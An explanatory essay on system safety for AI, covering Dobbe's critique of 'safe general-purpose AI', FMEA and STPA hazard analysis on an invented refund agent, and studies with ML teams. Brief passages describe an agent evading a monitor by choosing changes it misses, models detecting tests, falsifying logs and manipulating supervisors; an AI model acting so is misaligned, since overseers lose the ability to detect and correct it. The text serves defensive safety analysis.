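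In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. The system met its specification in this respect, so it was reliable but unsafe.

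Weather forecasting in aviation is the opposite case, where the flight is safe even though the model is unreliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) points out that an AI model can get the weather wrong without endangering a flight, because crews receive new measurements along the way and know how to respond to a sudden change. The flight is safe only because the pilots and instruments are reliable enough to make up for the model's errors.

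Making one part more reliable can make the whole system less safe. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips, and an alert driver corrects 99 per cent of these mistakes. The car then crashes once in 100,000 trips. An update reduces the mistakes to one in 10,000 trips, but the driver now sees so few that they stop paying attention and correct only half. The car now crashes once in 20,000 trips, five times as often as before. If the driver had stayed alert, the update would have cut crashes by nine tenths. Reliability is therefore often a good guide to safety, but only while the rest of the system stays the same.

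### Seven lessons from system safety

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, based his 2022 chapter on seven lessons that Leveson had drawn from recurring problems with automated systems. He asked how each would change AI development.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe asks developers to do |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including where the data come from and how people use the output |
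| Accidents involve the whole system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately | Set constraints on people, organisations and software, and make someone responsible for each |
| There may be better ways to describe risk than probabilities | Assume the model will fail, and plan how to prevent harm when it does |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Change the environment so that people can notice and correct mistakes |
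| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software, its suppliers and its cloud services in the hazard analysis |
| Systems tend to move towards higher risk | Keep checking them through audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems without fear |

Predictive policing shows why it matters how much of the system an analyst examines. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if officers already police some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will go on making more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version of the model, and the bias returns. To find the cause, an analyst would have to look at the police force as well as the model.

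Dobbe recommends describing the AI as a controller that must meet four conditions, rather than aiming for a low probability of error. It needs goals that include safety constraints, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe the state of that process, and an accurate model of how it behaves. He applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system could affect the families' lives, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if the developers had included the families' finances and health in their analysis, they would have seen the need for a proper way to appeal.

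Probabilities would still have been useful, because officials deciding how many people to employ on appeals would need to know how many accusations were likely to be wrong. Leveson says only that there may be better ways to understand and communicate risk, and these can be used alongside probabilities.

The lesson about operators applies to laws that require a person to oversee an AI system. Dobbe warns that this person may approve whatever the system recommends and then take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Leveson's design principles are to give operators more than one way to keep the system safe, let them act in small steps with time for feedback, and make errors visible while they are still reversible. A benefits office could follow all three by suspending a payment for a week before cancelling it, but they are harder to follow in a car that is about to crash.

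### The curse of flexibility

Leveson's "curse of flexibility" comes from the lack of physical limits on software, which leaves people's ability to understand it as the limit. A bridge designer has to respect the strength of steel, but a programmer can keep adding functions until nobody understands how they interact. When something goes wrong, adding another layer of software is often cheaper than redesigning the system.

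Leveson attributes nearly all the serious accidents involving software over a 20-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, met its requirements. She thinks the worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do "or even what it should not do". Outsourcing adds to the danger because the programmers are further from the people who know how the system will operate.

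Dobbe considers large language models an especially bad case because they are so flexible and developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. The idea of reliability is also hard to apply to a model if nobody has specified what it should do with most of its possible inputs, because its behavior on those inputs can't be checked. Developers instead report how often the model's answers match those in a test, which measures neither safety nor, strictly speaking, reliability.

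### Drift and blame

The lessons about drift and blame concern what happens after a system goes into use. Boeing made the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an existing aircraft, and it crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after its new automation forced the nose down. Dobbe's summary of his chapter lists the causes that the US House of Representatives found besides the technical faults, including pressure to compete with Airbus, false assumptions about the technology and the pilots, concealment, and too much influence over the regulator. A company can evidently lose safe habits even in an industry as well known for its safety culture as aviation.

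Dobbe proposes what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a just culture. An organisation agrees in advance how it will handle mistakes, keeps that process separate from performance reviews, allows appeals and includes people who know the work. People are still responsible for their mistakes, but the process is meant to stop them hiding information that others need to prevent the next accident.

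Dobbe admits that applying these lessons to AI is not straightforward, and that people can use system safety methods irresponsibly, as they can any other tool. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more likely people are to take passing it as proof that the system is safe.

### Technical safety problems in real deployments

Some of Dobbe's argument comes from an earlier comparison between AI safety research and real failures. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of technical problems that could lead to accidents. Raji and Dobbe looked for real cases of three of these problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020.

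One problem is safe exploration, or how a system can learn without doing harm in the process. Raji and Dobbe illustrate this problem with the Tesla crash and a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its test driver was looking at a phone. Both companies were gathering data on public roads to improve their software. Both had safeguards of the kind technical researchers recommend. Uber's managers could review the test drivers' behavior but rarely did. The Tesla driver could override the car, but he had come to rely on it and did not react.

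Another problem is avoiding negative side effects. The example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The harm came from the data used to build the system, whereas researchers usually think of side effects as results of what an AI does. The case also shows a limit of Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident, which requires the harm to be unexpected and so excludes a company that expects to harm its customers and goes ahead. In system safety, the harm would still be a loss, because the people affected wanted to prevent it.

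The last problem is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people lack the resources to check its work often. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt to a new drug in 2018, which regulators had approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They give this as a reason the project closed, but their source for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug's discovery.

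They conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction, and more often blame poor interactions between the technology, its users and other people. The evidence for this is limited because they had only a handful of cases, which they chose as illustrations. They also write that the NTSB named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but according to Dobbe's later chapter, the NTSB gave the test driver's role as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors.

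Better technology would also have helped, since neither crash would have killed anyone if the car had recognised what was in front of it and braked in time. The two crashes are good evidence that a safeguard can exist and still fail because of how an organisation or a driver uses it, but they don't show that work on the model matters less.

### Dobbe's argument against "safe general-purpose AI"

In January 2025, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Dobbe replied a week later that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

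1. Safety belongs to a whole system, including people and organisations. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and filters, and defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.
2. Researchers therefore confuse safety with the reliability of a model. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority.
3. Developers can foresee many malfunctions. They should not call the results "unintended harms" or expect ordinary users to prevent them.
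4. The technical and social parts of a system affect each other, so separate groups of experts cannot deal with them one at a time.
5. Designers have to start from what safety requires in a particular setting and work down to what the model must do. Adding filters or further training to a finished model may make it more reliable but cannot make it safe.
6. General-purpose AI suffers from the curse of flexibility more than any other software, because nobody fully understands the models and other companies build products on them.
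7. Larger models are not necessarily better, and building them damages the environment.
8. Measures to reduce the remaining risk may come too late, because nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from such a model.

The Tesla crash is better evidence that reliable equipment can cause an accident, because the facial recognition example involves deliberate abuse. The premise about larger models is the least useful. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that training with more computing power was still making models more capable. Environmental damage is a real loss, but it would not make general-purpose AI a contradiction. A small general-purpose model would also raise the same questions about its setting.

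The central argument depends only on the premises about systems and settings. People can specify what safety requires only for a particular use, and a general-purpose model has no particular use, so calling the model safe has no clear meaning. Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" when he asks whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe, but by the same reasoning, calling it unsafe has no clear meaning either.

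That answer depends on the separate claim that making a system more general makes it more complex and so adds hazards. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the amount of risk, and Dobbe does not compare accidents involving general-purpose and specialised models. His more modest practical advice is to choose a simpler model, or another solution altogether, in many safety-critical settings.

His conclusion also applies to a model on its own, not to every product that contains one. If a hospital uses a language model only to draft letters, which a doctor then checks, engineers can list the possible losses in that setting, such as a wrong dose in a letter to a patient's GP, and decide how to prevent them. It is therefore coherent to speak of a safe use of general-purpose AI.

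### Hazards that come from the model

The interim edition of the 2025 report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), defined system safety and warned that general-purpose AI had no well-established safety engineering practices. The full report discussed system safety under lessons from other fields and explained that accidents can have more complicated causes than the failure of a component. It also recommended safety of the intended function, an approach that looks for dangers in a system that is working correctly. Dobbe welcomed the mention of system safety but complained that it did not appear in the executive summary.

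The report also agrees with Dobbe that the range of uses makes safety hard to establish. For example, people speak thousands of languages, and nobody can test a language model thoroughly in all of them. Dobbe sees this as a reason to avoid general-purpose models in many critical settings. A company that has already released one cannot analyse every setting where it might be used, and its customers may not know enough about the model to do it themselves.

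Before knowing who will use a model, a developer can test whether it gives instructions for making a weapon. Failing the test would be a problem in a great many products, though passing it would not make all of them safe. Battery makers face a simpler version of this problem. They may not know whether a battery will end up in a phone or a wheelchair, and they cannot show that either product is safe, but they can check that the battery does not catch fire while charging, which would be dangerous in both.

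This matters most to researchers who fear that a model may pursue aims of its own. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that general-purpose systems can act on unintended goals that are hard to predict. It cited an argument that tests may be unable to establish the safety of an advanced agent that makes long-term plans and can tell a test from real use. On this view, the model itself can be the source of the hazard, and training its users better would not remove that hazard. This view is compatible with Dobbe's premise that no model is safe on its own, since a model could still be dangerous in almost any setting that gave it enough power.

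Such a model would also be harder to analyse with system safety methods. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried three of these methods on a typical AI company's use of coding agents. One was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find ways that ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection.

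Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful changes that a coding agent makes by accident. If the agent were trying to get a harmful change past the monitor and could predict what it tends to miss, the agent would choose a change of that kind. The monitor might then catch almost nothing, although its measured reliability on accidental changes would still be 99 per cent.

Even so, the harm such an agent could do would depend on what it could access and who could stop it, which are both properties of the system around it. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers analyse the system as well as test their models, because testing a model will not reveal gaps in how a company supervises it.

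### What changed in the 2026 report

The 2026 edition moved towards Dobbe's position in some respects and away from it in others. The table compares the two editions.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | Models combined with components such as interfaces or filters | Models combined with components such as a chat interface |
| **Safety** | Avoiding harmful outputs | Being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction |
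| **Safety analysis** | Studies how component failures could create hazards | Also studies interactions between subsystems, human factors and surroundings |
| **Scope** | Includes bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | Concentrates on risks from the most capable AI |

The new description of safety analysis is the clearest improvement by Dobbe's standards. It includes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method based on STAMP, among the methods that researchers have applied to AI. Dobbe informally reviewed this edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him about hazard analysis, was one of its core writers.

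The definition of a system still leaves out people. Bengio and colleagues also define a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, whereas Leveson defines it as a state that designers can keep the system out of. They list system safety analysis as one entry in a long table of methods, but then discuss benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The narrower scope also leaves less room for harms like those in the Dutch benefits scandal, although they intend other international assessments to cover such concerns.

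Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A developer who fears that a model may behave well only during tests needs safeguards around it that work even if the test results are wrong.

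## Hazard analysis applied to AI systems

Before engineers can choose safeguards for an AI system, they have to work out what could go wrong. They often borrow one of two methods from other industries. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each part or step can fail, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent.

An invented example shows how the two differ. An electronics retailer uses a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders, issue or refuse refunds, and pass claims to staff.

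### FMEA

According to *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), a team doing an FMEA lists what each part or step should do, the ways it could fail (its failure modes), and the causes and effects of each failure. The team then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. The retailer's table might begin like this.

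| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Opens another customer's order | A stranger learns a home address | Two customers share a name | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Check the claim | Rejects a claim that meets the policy | The customer loses money | The agent misreads the policy | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Pay | Pays twice | The retailer loses the price of an item | A slow confirmation prompts a second attempt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
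| Reply | Leaves out the payment date | The customer has to ask again | The template has no date | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |

The leaked address gets the same priority as the missing date. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains why such results are unreliable. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no definite meaning.

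The ranking can even depend on which numbers a team picks for severity. If another team agrees on the order of severity but scores the four failures 10, 3, 2 and 1, the leaked address gets 100 and the rejected claim 84, so the two swap places in the ranking.

Quality Digest (2020) gives an example from manufacturing. A defect that can kill a customer scores 10, 8 and 3, and a defect that causes minor annoyance scores 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the scores gives 240 for both defects. Car makers used to deal with this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. Their newer handbook drops the multiplication, according to *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, a page from AIAG, the American industry body that co-wrote the handbook. Teams now look up each combination of scores in a table that gives severity the most weight.

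The occurrence score is especially hard to assign for AI. A company that makes bearings may have years of records on how often they crack, but the retailer has no such records for a model that came out last month.

### STPA

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. An analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out what could cause them.

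To find the losses, the analyst lists everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values, then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence, and its description should not mention a faulty part, because that would narrow the search for causes too early.

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| L1: A customer goes without money the retailer owes them | H1: The retailer has closed a valid claim without paying |
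| L2: The retailer loses money on false claims | H2: A refund is on its way for a false claim |
| L3: A customer's private details reach a stranger | H3: One customer's order details are in another's conversation |

H1 is not yet a loss, because the customer may still complain and get the money. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the retailer must not close a valid claim without paying". The analyst also writes constraints for recovery, such as "if the retailer closes a valid claim without paying, somebody must find it and pay".

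The retailer's control structure includes its managers and the company that supplies the model.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The agent's model | Train, replace and retire versions | Test results; complaints from business customers |
| Managers | The agent | Write the refund policy; suspend automatic refunds | Weekly report on refunds and customer ratings |
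| Agent | Refunds | Pay, refuse or pass to staff | Order records; customers' messages; payment confirmations |

Including a control action does not assume that anyone will obey it. For example, the agent may misapply a policy the managers write, which a later step addresses. But the structure already shows one weakness, which is that the supplier and the managers both shape the agent's behaviour but have no link to each other. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers who share a process in this way may make wrong assumptions about each other's actions.

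Next, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table shows this step for one action by each controller.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund | The claim is valid (H1) | The claim is false (H2) | The agent pays before checking whether the goods have come back (H2) | Not applicable |
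| Managers suspend automatic refunds | The agent is paying false claims (H2) | No staff are free to handle claims (H1) | The agent has been paying false claims for days (H2) | Managers lift the suspension before fixing the fault (H2), or keep it while valid claims pile up (H1) |
| Supplier replaces the model | The current version reveals other customers' orders (H3) | The new version applies the policy differently (H1, H2) | The managers have not yet tested the new version (H1, H2) | Not applicable |

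Every entry includes the circumstances, because paying a refund is usually right and is unsafe only in some situations. The last column applies only to actions that continue over time.

The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the hazards could arise. A controller might give an unsafe command because its rules are flawed, its information is missing or late, or its model of the situation is wrong. A safe command might also have no effect. For example, the agent might correctly refund a card that has since expired. The money returns to the retailer, the agent isn't notified, and the customer remains unpaid. To cover security, the analyst considers how an attacker could cause the same hazards, perhaps by sending a forged photo of a damaged item.

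### A hazard with no failed part

Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once stopped Washington state's ferries, even though the ferries and the cars' anti-theft devices all worked as their designers intended. The devices, fitted by the rental company, disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The moving ferries triggered them in the parked cars, and nobody could drive the cars ashore.

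The retailer could have an accident of the same kind. Suppose its policy says that a customer with a faulty item must send a photo of the fault. Headphones that make no sound look normal in a photo. The first version of the model cannot resolve such claims and passes them to staff, who pay them. The supplier then releases a version that follows instructions more exactly, and it refuses these claims.

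The managers notice nothing, because their weekly report covers refunds and customer ratings, and the agent asks for a rating only after paying a refund. Refunds fall and the ratings stay high. The managers conclude that fewer products are faulty and don't change the policy, while valid claims go unpaid.

No part has failed. The agent applied the policy as written, the new model was better at following instructions, and the report was accurate. An analyst using STPA would reach this scenario by starting from hazard H1 and checking what the managers would need to know to prevent it. They need information about refusals, and the control structure shows that they don't get any.

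The FMEA table also includes rejected claims, but only those in which the agent fails to apply the policy, and here it applied the policy correctly. A thoughtful FMEA team might still have noticed the problem with silent headphones, but the procedure would not have led them to the weekly report or the supplier's update.

The remedies follow from the scenario. Staff could check a sample of refused claims every week, and the report could list refusals by reason. The supplier could notify the managers of a new version so they can test it on old claims before it is used with customers.

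### Adaptations for machine learning

Researchers have adapted both STPA and an older method, the Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), to machines with machine-learning components. In a HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, experts go through a design element by element. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" with a property such as flow to identify possible deviations, such as "no flow", and consider the effects of each.

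*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. It adds guide words including "incomplete" and "perturbed", the latter for data that an attacker has altered. The test case is an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, the guide word "no" covers missing camera data, which could send the robot off course. A second, acoustic guidance system would help. At the development level, a "wrong" label on a training image could make the model less accurate.

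Connecting the levels is hard, for instance when showing which labelling mistake could send the robot off course. The method links deviations that share a guide word, but experts often choose different words for the same thing, and the method's developers concede that the links then fail. The developers also sketched a network of probabilities to connect causes, but its numbers were only illustrative.

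In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that had applied STPA to such systems, most often self-driving vehicles. They identified two gaps: only two of the papers modelled how developers had built the system as well as how it operated, and all 31 treated the machine-learning model as a single component.

DeepSTPA, a version of STPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers inside the neural network. Its creators applied it to an emergency brake for cars whose software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One unsafe action they identified is a developer designing a reward that omits something the brake should do. A standard STPA of the brake in operation would probably identify the brake's failure to act without tracing it back to the reward.

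Extending the analysis to development makes sense because a model's mistakes often originate in its training. The case for analysing layers is weaker. One of the "unsafe control actions" at this level is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true value. This gap could cause a bad command but is not itself a command, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to distinguish causes from commands. Some of the resulting safety requirements, such as using more varied training data, are also standard practice, so developers would hardly need a hazard analysis to identify them.

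Qi, Dong and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and standard STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and difficult. These ratings are their own judgements, and they do not provide a count of hazards. A larger diagram will nearly always produce a longer list of hazards, so the comparison does not show whether the extra entries were worth the work.

### Applications to general-purpose models

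More recent studies apply STPA to language models that use tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to a colleague. The harm comes from combining the tools, each of which worked.

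The researchers listed the people affected, what each valued and the corresponding losses, then turned these into requirements and finally into rules that software can enforce. One rule blocks any email containing private details that its recipient should not see. Another requires the agent to email everyone invited whenever it changes an event. Separate software would check each action before it happens, so that safety does not depend on the agent following instructions.

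They tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If the appointment is marked as public in the calendar, the rules let the email go out. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. They describe their process as an adaptation of STPA, but it leaves out modelling the control structure, the step that revealed the retailer's missing feedback.

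Carlucci and colleagues kept that step in their study of coding agents at a typical AI company. One hazard they identified was safeguards that no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe control action was the company's safety staff shutting down an agent only after it has done harm. This could happen even if no part is faulty, because a warning may wait in a queue or approval may take too long. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in use.

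They also used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety policies. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody with the corresponding power to restrict it. The companies may have such a person without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with a book by Leveson, extends the control structure to regulators, courts and public debate. Its author had used Leveson's ideas at the UK government's AI Security Institute to model the risk of losing control of AI. The essay recommends checking how well each controller can sense what is happening, understand it, decide and act. For instance, a company that relies on logs cannot see what an agent is doing if the agent can falsify those logs.

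The essay's most important point is that AI can act on the people and institutions meant to control it. Unlike a valve, an AI system could help to spread propaganda, sabotage research or manipulate its supervisors. This could weaken supervision and let the system do more of the same. The retailer would create a simple version of this problem by letting the agent write the weekly report on its own work.

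This can happen without the AI intending it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that coding agents write not only code but also the tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge the agents' work. An agent's systematic mistakes could gradually become part of the standard reviewers use to catch them.

### Limits of the methods

STPA begins by identifying the losses to prevent, and people may disagree about them. Suppose that, among 1,000 claims for a $50 item, the photo rule stops 40 false claims and 60 valid ones. It saves the retailer $2,000 and costs its customers $3,000. An analyst can show that the rule trades one loss for another, but the method doesn't determine whose loss matters more. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the losses, and say that management, regulators or customers may decide which ones to include. If managers alone decide, they may leave out the customers'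 $3,000.

AI models also change much faster than most of the equipment for which engineers developed these methods. When a supplier replaces a model, the analysis can become outdated even if the controllers and commands stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues warn that monitoring tuned to the old model may suit the new one badly from the first day. The retailer could limit the work by marking every scenario that depends on the model's behaviour and retesting those after each update. Giving the agent a new tool would also require new analysis, because it adds control actions that nobody has examined.

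Some systems may not fit the usual control-loop diagram. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes in a simple control loop. The prompts did not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, with AI that changes its own training, or with no single controller.

A harder problem is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. The types cover the ways a command can be unsafe, but not the situations that could make it unsafe, which nobody can list in full because a customer can type anything. STPA still works fairly well when an agent has few commands. The retailer's agent can only pay, refuse or pass on the claim, whatever the customer types, and engineers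 can put a check on each action. Its replies are less restricted, and it could promise a refund that the policy forbids. An agent with a command line can run almost any program, so a list of its control actions would be either endless or too vague to help. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a single task largely for this reason.

Completing an analysis can also give false confidence. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations sometimes carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards, so they present their results as candidates rather than a complete list.

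In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that lets reviewers look for gaps. This should help them find scenarios that an analyst missed when working from a given diagram, but it is less likely to help if the diagram itself is incomplete. For example, if the analyst left out the model supplier, the structure would not reveal that scenarios involving the supplier were missing.

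Analysts now use language models for some hazard analysis, which adds risks. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, and they caution that this may have skewed what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis. The hazards included a report released with unresolved errors and an analysis steered by a tampered system description.

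Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They give no figures, and for details they refer readers to presentations at workshops on their own method. Even if they are right, finding more scenarios may not prevent more accidents, because a team also has to decide which ones to fix. FMEA's priority numbers are a poor guide to that decision, but STPA gives no estimate of likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the underlying problems occur. The retailer could collect such data through its weekly check of refused claims, which might also reveal valid claims refused for a reason no analyst had listed.

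## Studies of safety engineering methods with machine-learning teams

Most of the hazard analyses described so far were done by researchers who chose the systems and drew the diagrams themselves, and who had no product to launch. A few studies have looked at whether people who work on commercial AI find FMEA and STPA useful, what applying these methods to an AI product reveals, and how to make STPA easier to learn.

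### What practitioners thought of the methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as software that treats some groups unfairly. Eleven were researchers, nine advised product teams or reviewed their systems, eight were managers and two were engineers. Participants first described how they currently found and reduced risks. The interviewer then explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with them for ten minutes.

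The participants did not agree on how to define the risks they were managing. Some looked for harm to users, some for breaches of their company's published AI principles, and a smaller number for violations of human rights. A product manager said sociologists tended to think about harms and engineers about failures, which is roughly how STPA and FMEA differ.

Engineers routinely tested models for accuracy but had to devise new tests of social risk for each project. Once a product was in use, the participants had no rigorous way to discover harm and depended on reports from users, the media or outside auditors.

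Other gaps concerned authority and time. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but some reviews were voluntary, and assessors could not always make anyone act on the results. In STPA's terms, they received feedback but sometimes had no control action. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and researchers for publications, so both groups could see a risk assessment as a delay. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing how a product might go wrong.

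One research scientist found it very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire system. Both FMEA and STPA begin with a description of the system, so a team with this problem would struggle at the first step.

The participants strongly agreed that the two methods would give this work some structure. FMEA was the more familiar, and a few said it resembled exercises in which they already imagined how a product could fail. But participants thought it covered too little of where and how people would use the product. They also doubted that anyone could list the functions of a large model, because its abilities are spread across the whole network. Some asked whether the effect of a failure should be described as harm to the company, the users or society.

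STPA appealed to participants because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose. One participant thought the control structure diagram would keep the list of possible problems from growing without limit. Another warned that such a diagram replaces social relationships with crude substitutes, so the analyst also needs someone who understands what it leaves out. Participants were unsure how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

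Participants expected the main obstacles to come from their own companies. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that a company might have to "hire an entirely new type of person". STPA would need more training than FMEA and more cooperation between teams, and participants wanted concrete evidence of its results before they tried it. This could delay adoption for a long time, since the most convincing evidence would come from companies that had already tried it.

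Neither method can settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not address objections to automating that judgement.

The interviews are good evidence of how these companies worked in 2022, but only weak evidence of how useful the methods are. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and a ten-minute discussion can show only whether an idea sounds useful. The interviews were also too short to get adequate comments on the last step of STPA. The participants may have been unusually sympathetic, because people whose job is to reduce harm have more reason to welcome such a method than engineers whose launches it might delay.

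Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems. They found much the same obstacles: teams had little incentive to use the tools, the industry moved quickly, and people underestimated the work of making a system robust. The two studies reach different conclusions about how well the methods suit machine learning, but both suggest that a better method alone would not be enough.

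### FMEA and STPA on the same product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) next tried FMEA and STPA on text-to-image software to see whether the methods could identify social and ethical risks without any changes to their procedures.

The researchers interviewed eight industry experts and held workshops with 15 professional artists to learn how companies build text-to-image software and how people use it. The lead author, with comments from three colleagues, then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters that block unsuitable prompts and pictures, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product to plan a video for a client. Applying each method to one stage took 10 to 12 hours, so the six analyses took about 60 to 72 hours in total.

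| Stage | FMEA: failure modes | Example | STPA: unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 22 | The filter for non-English text removes new English words | 22 | The responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining models | 14 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 16 | New filters are not ready for the launch |
| Using the product | 11 | The artist cannot enter prompts in their native language | 9 | The client gives the filmmaker the requirements late |
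| Total | 47 | | 47 | |

The equal totals are not enough to test Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA finds many more causes than older methods. The lists were not meant to be complete, and the analyst narrowed the scope of both methods, for example by applying FMEA to only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work. Failure modes and unsafe control actions are also different things, so the two totals of 47 are not equivalent.

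One useful result was that both methods identified the problem with new English words, which the researchers had not seen discussed widely for this kind of software. New words often come from marginalised groups. If a filter mistakes them for another language and removes the captions that contain them, the model has less chance to learn what they mean. The software may then handle prompts from artists in those groups badly, even though the filter was meant only to remove text in other languages.

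STPA also identified problems between teams. If the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements late, the product team may prepare the data without the necessary filters. The resulting dataset could be of poor quality, contain harmful material or leave some groups out. At the second stage, the analysis found that the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results of the filter that checks the model's pictures, so the team would have trouble noticing that its settings were causing pictures to be blocked.

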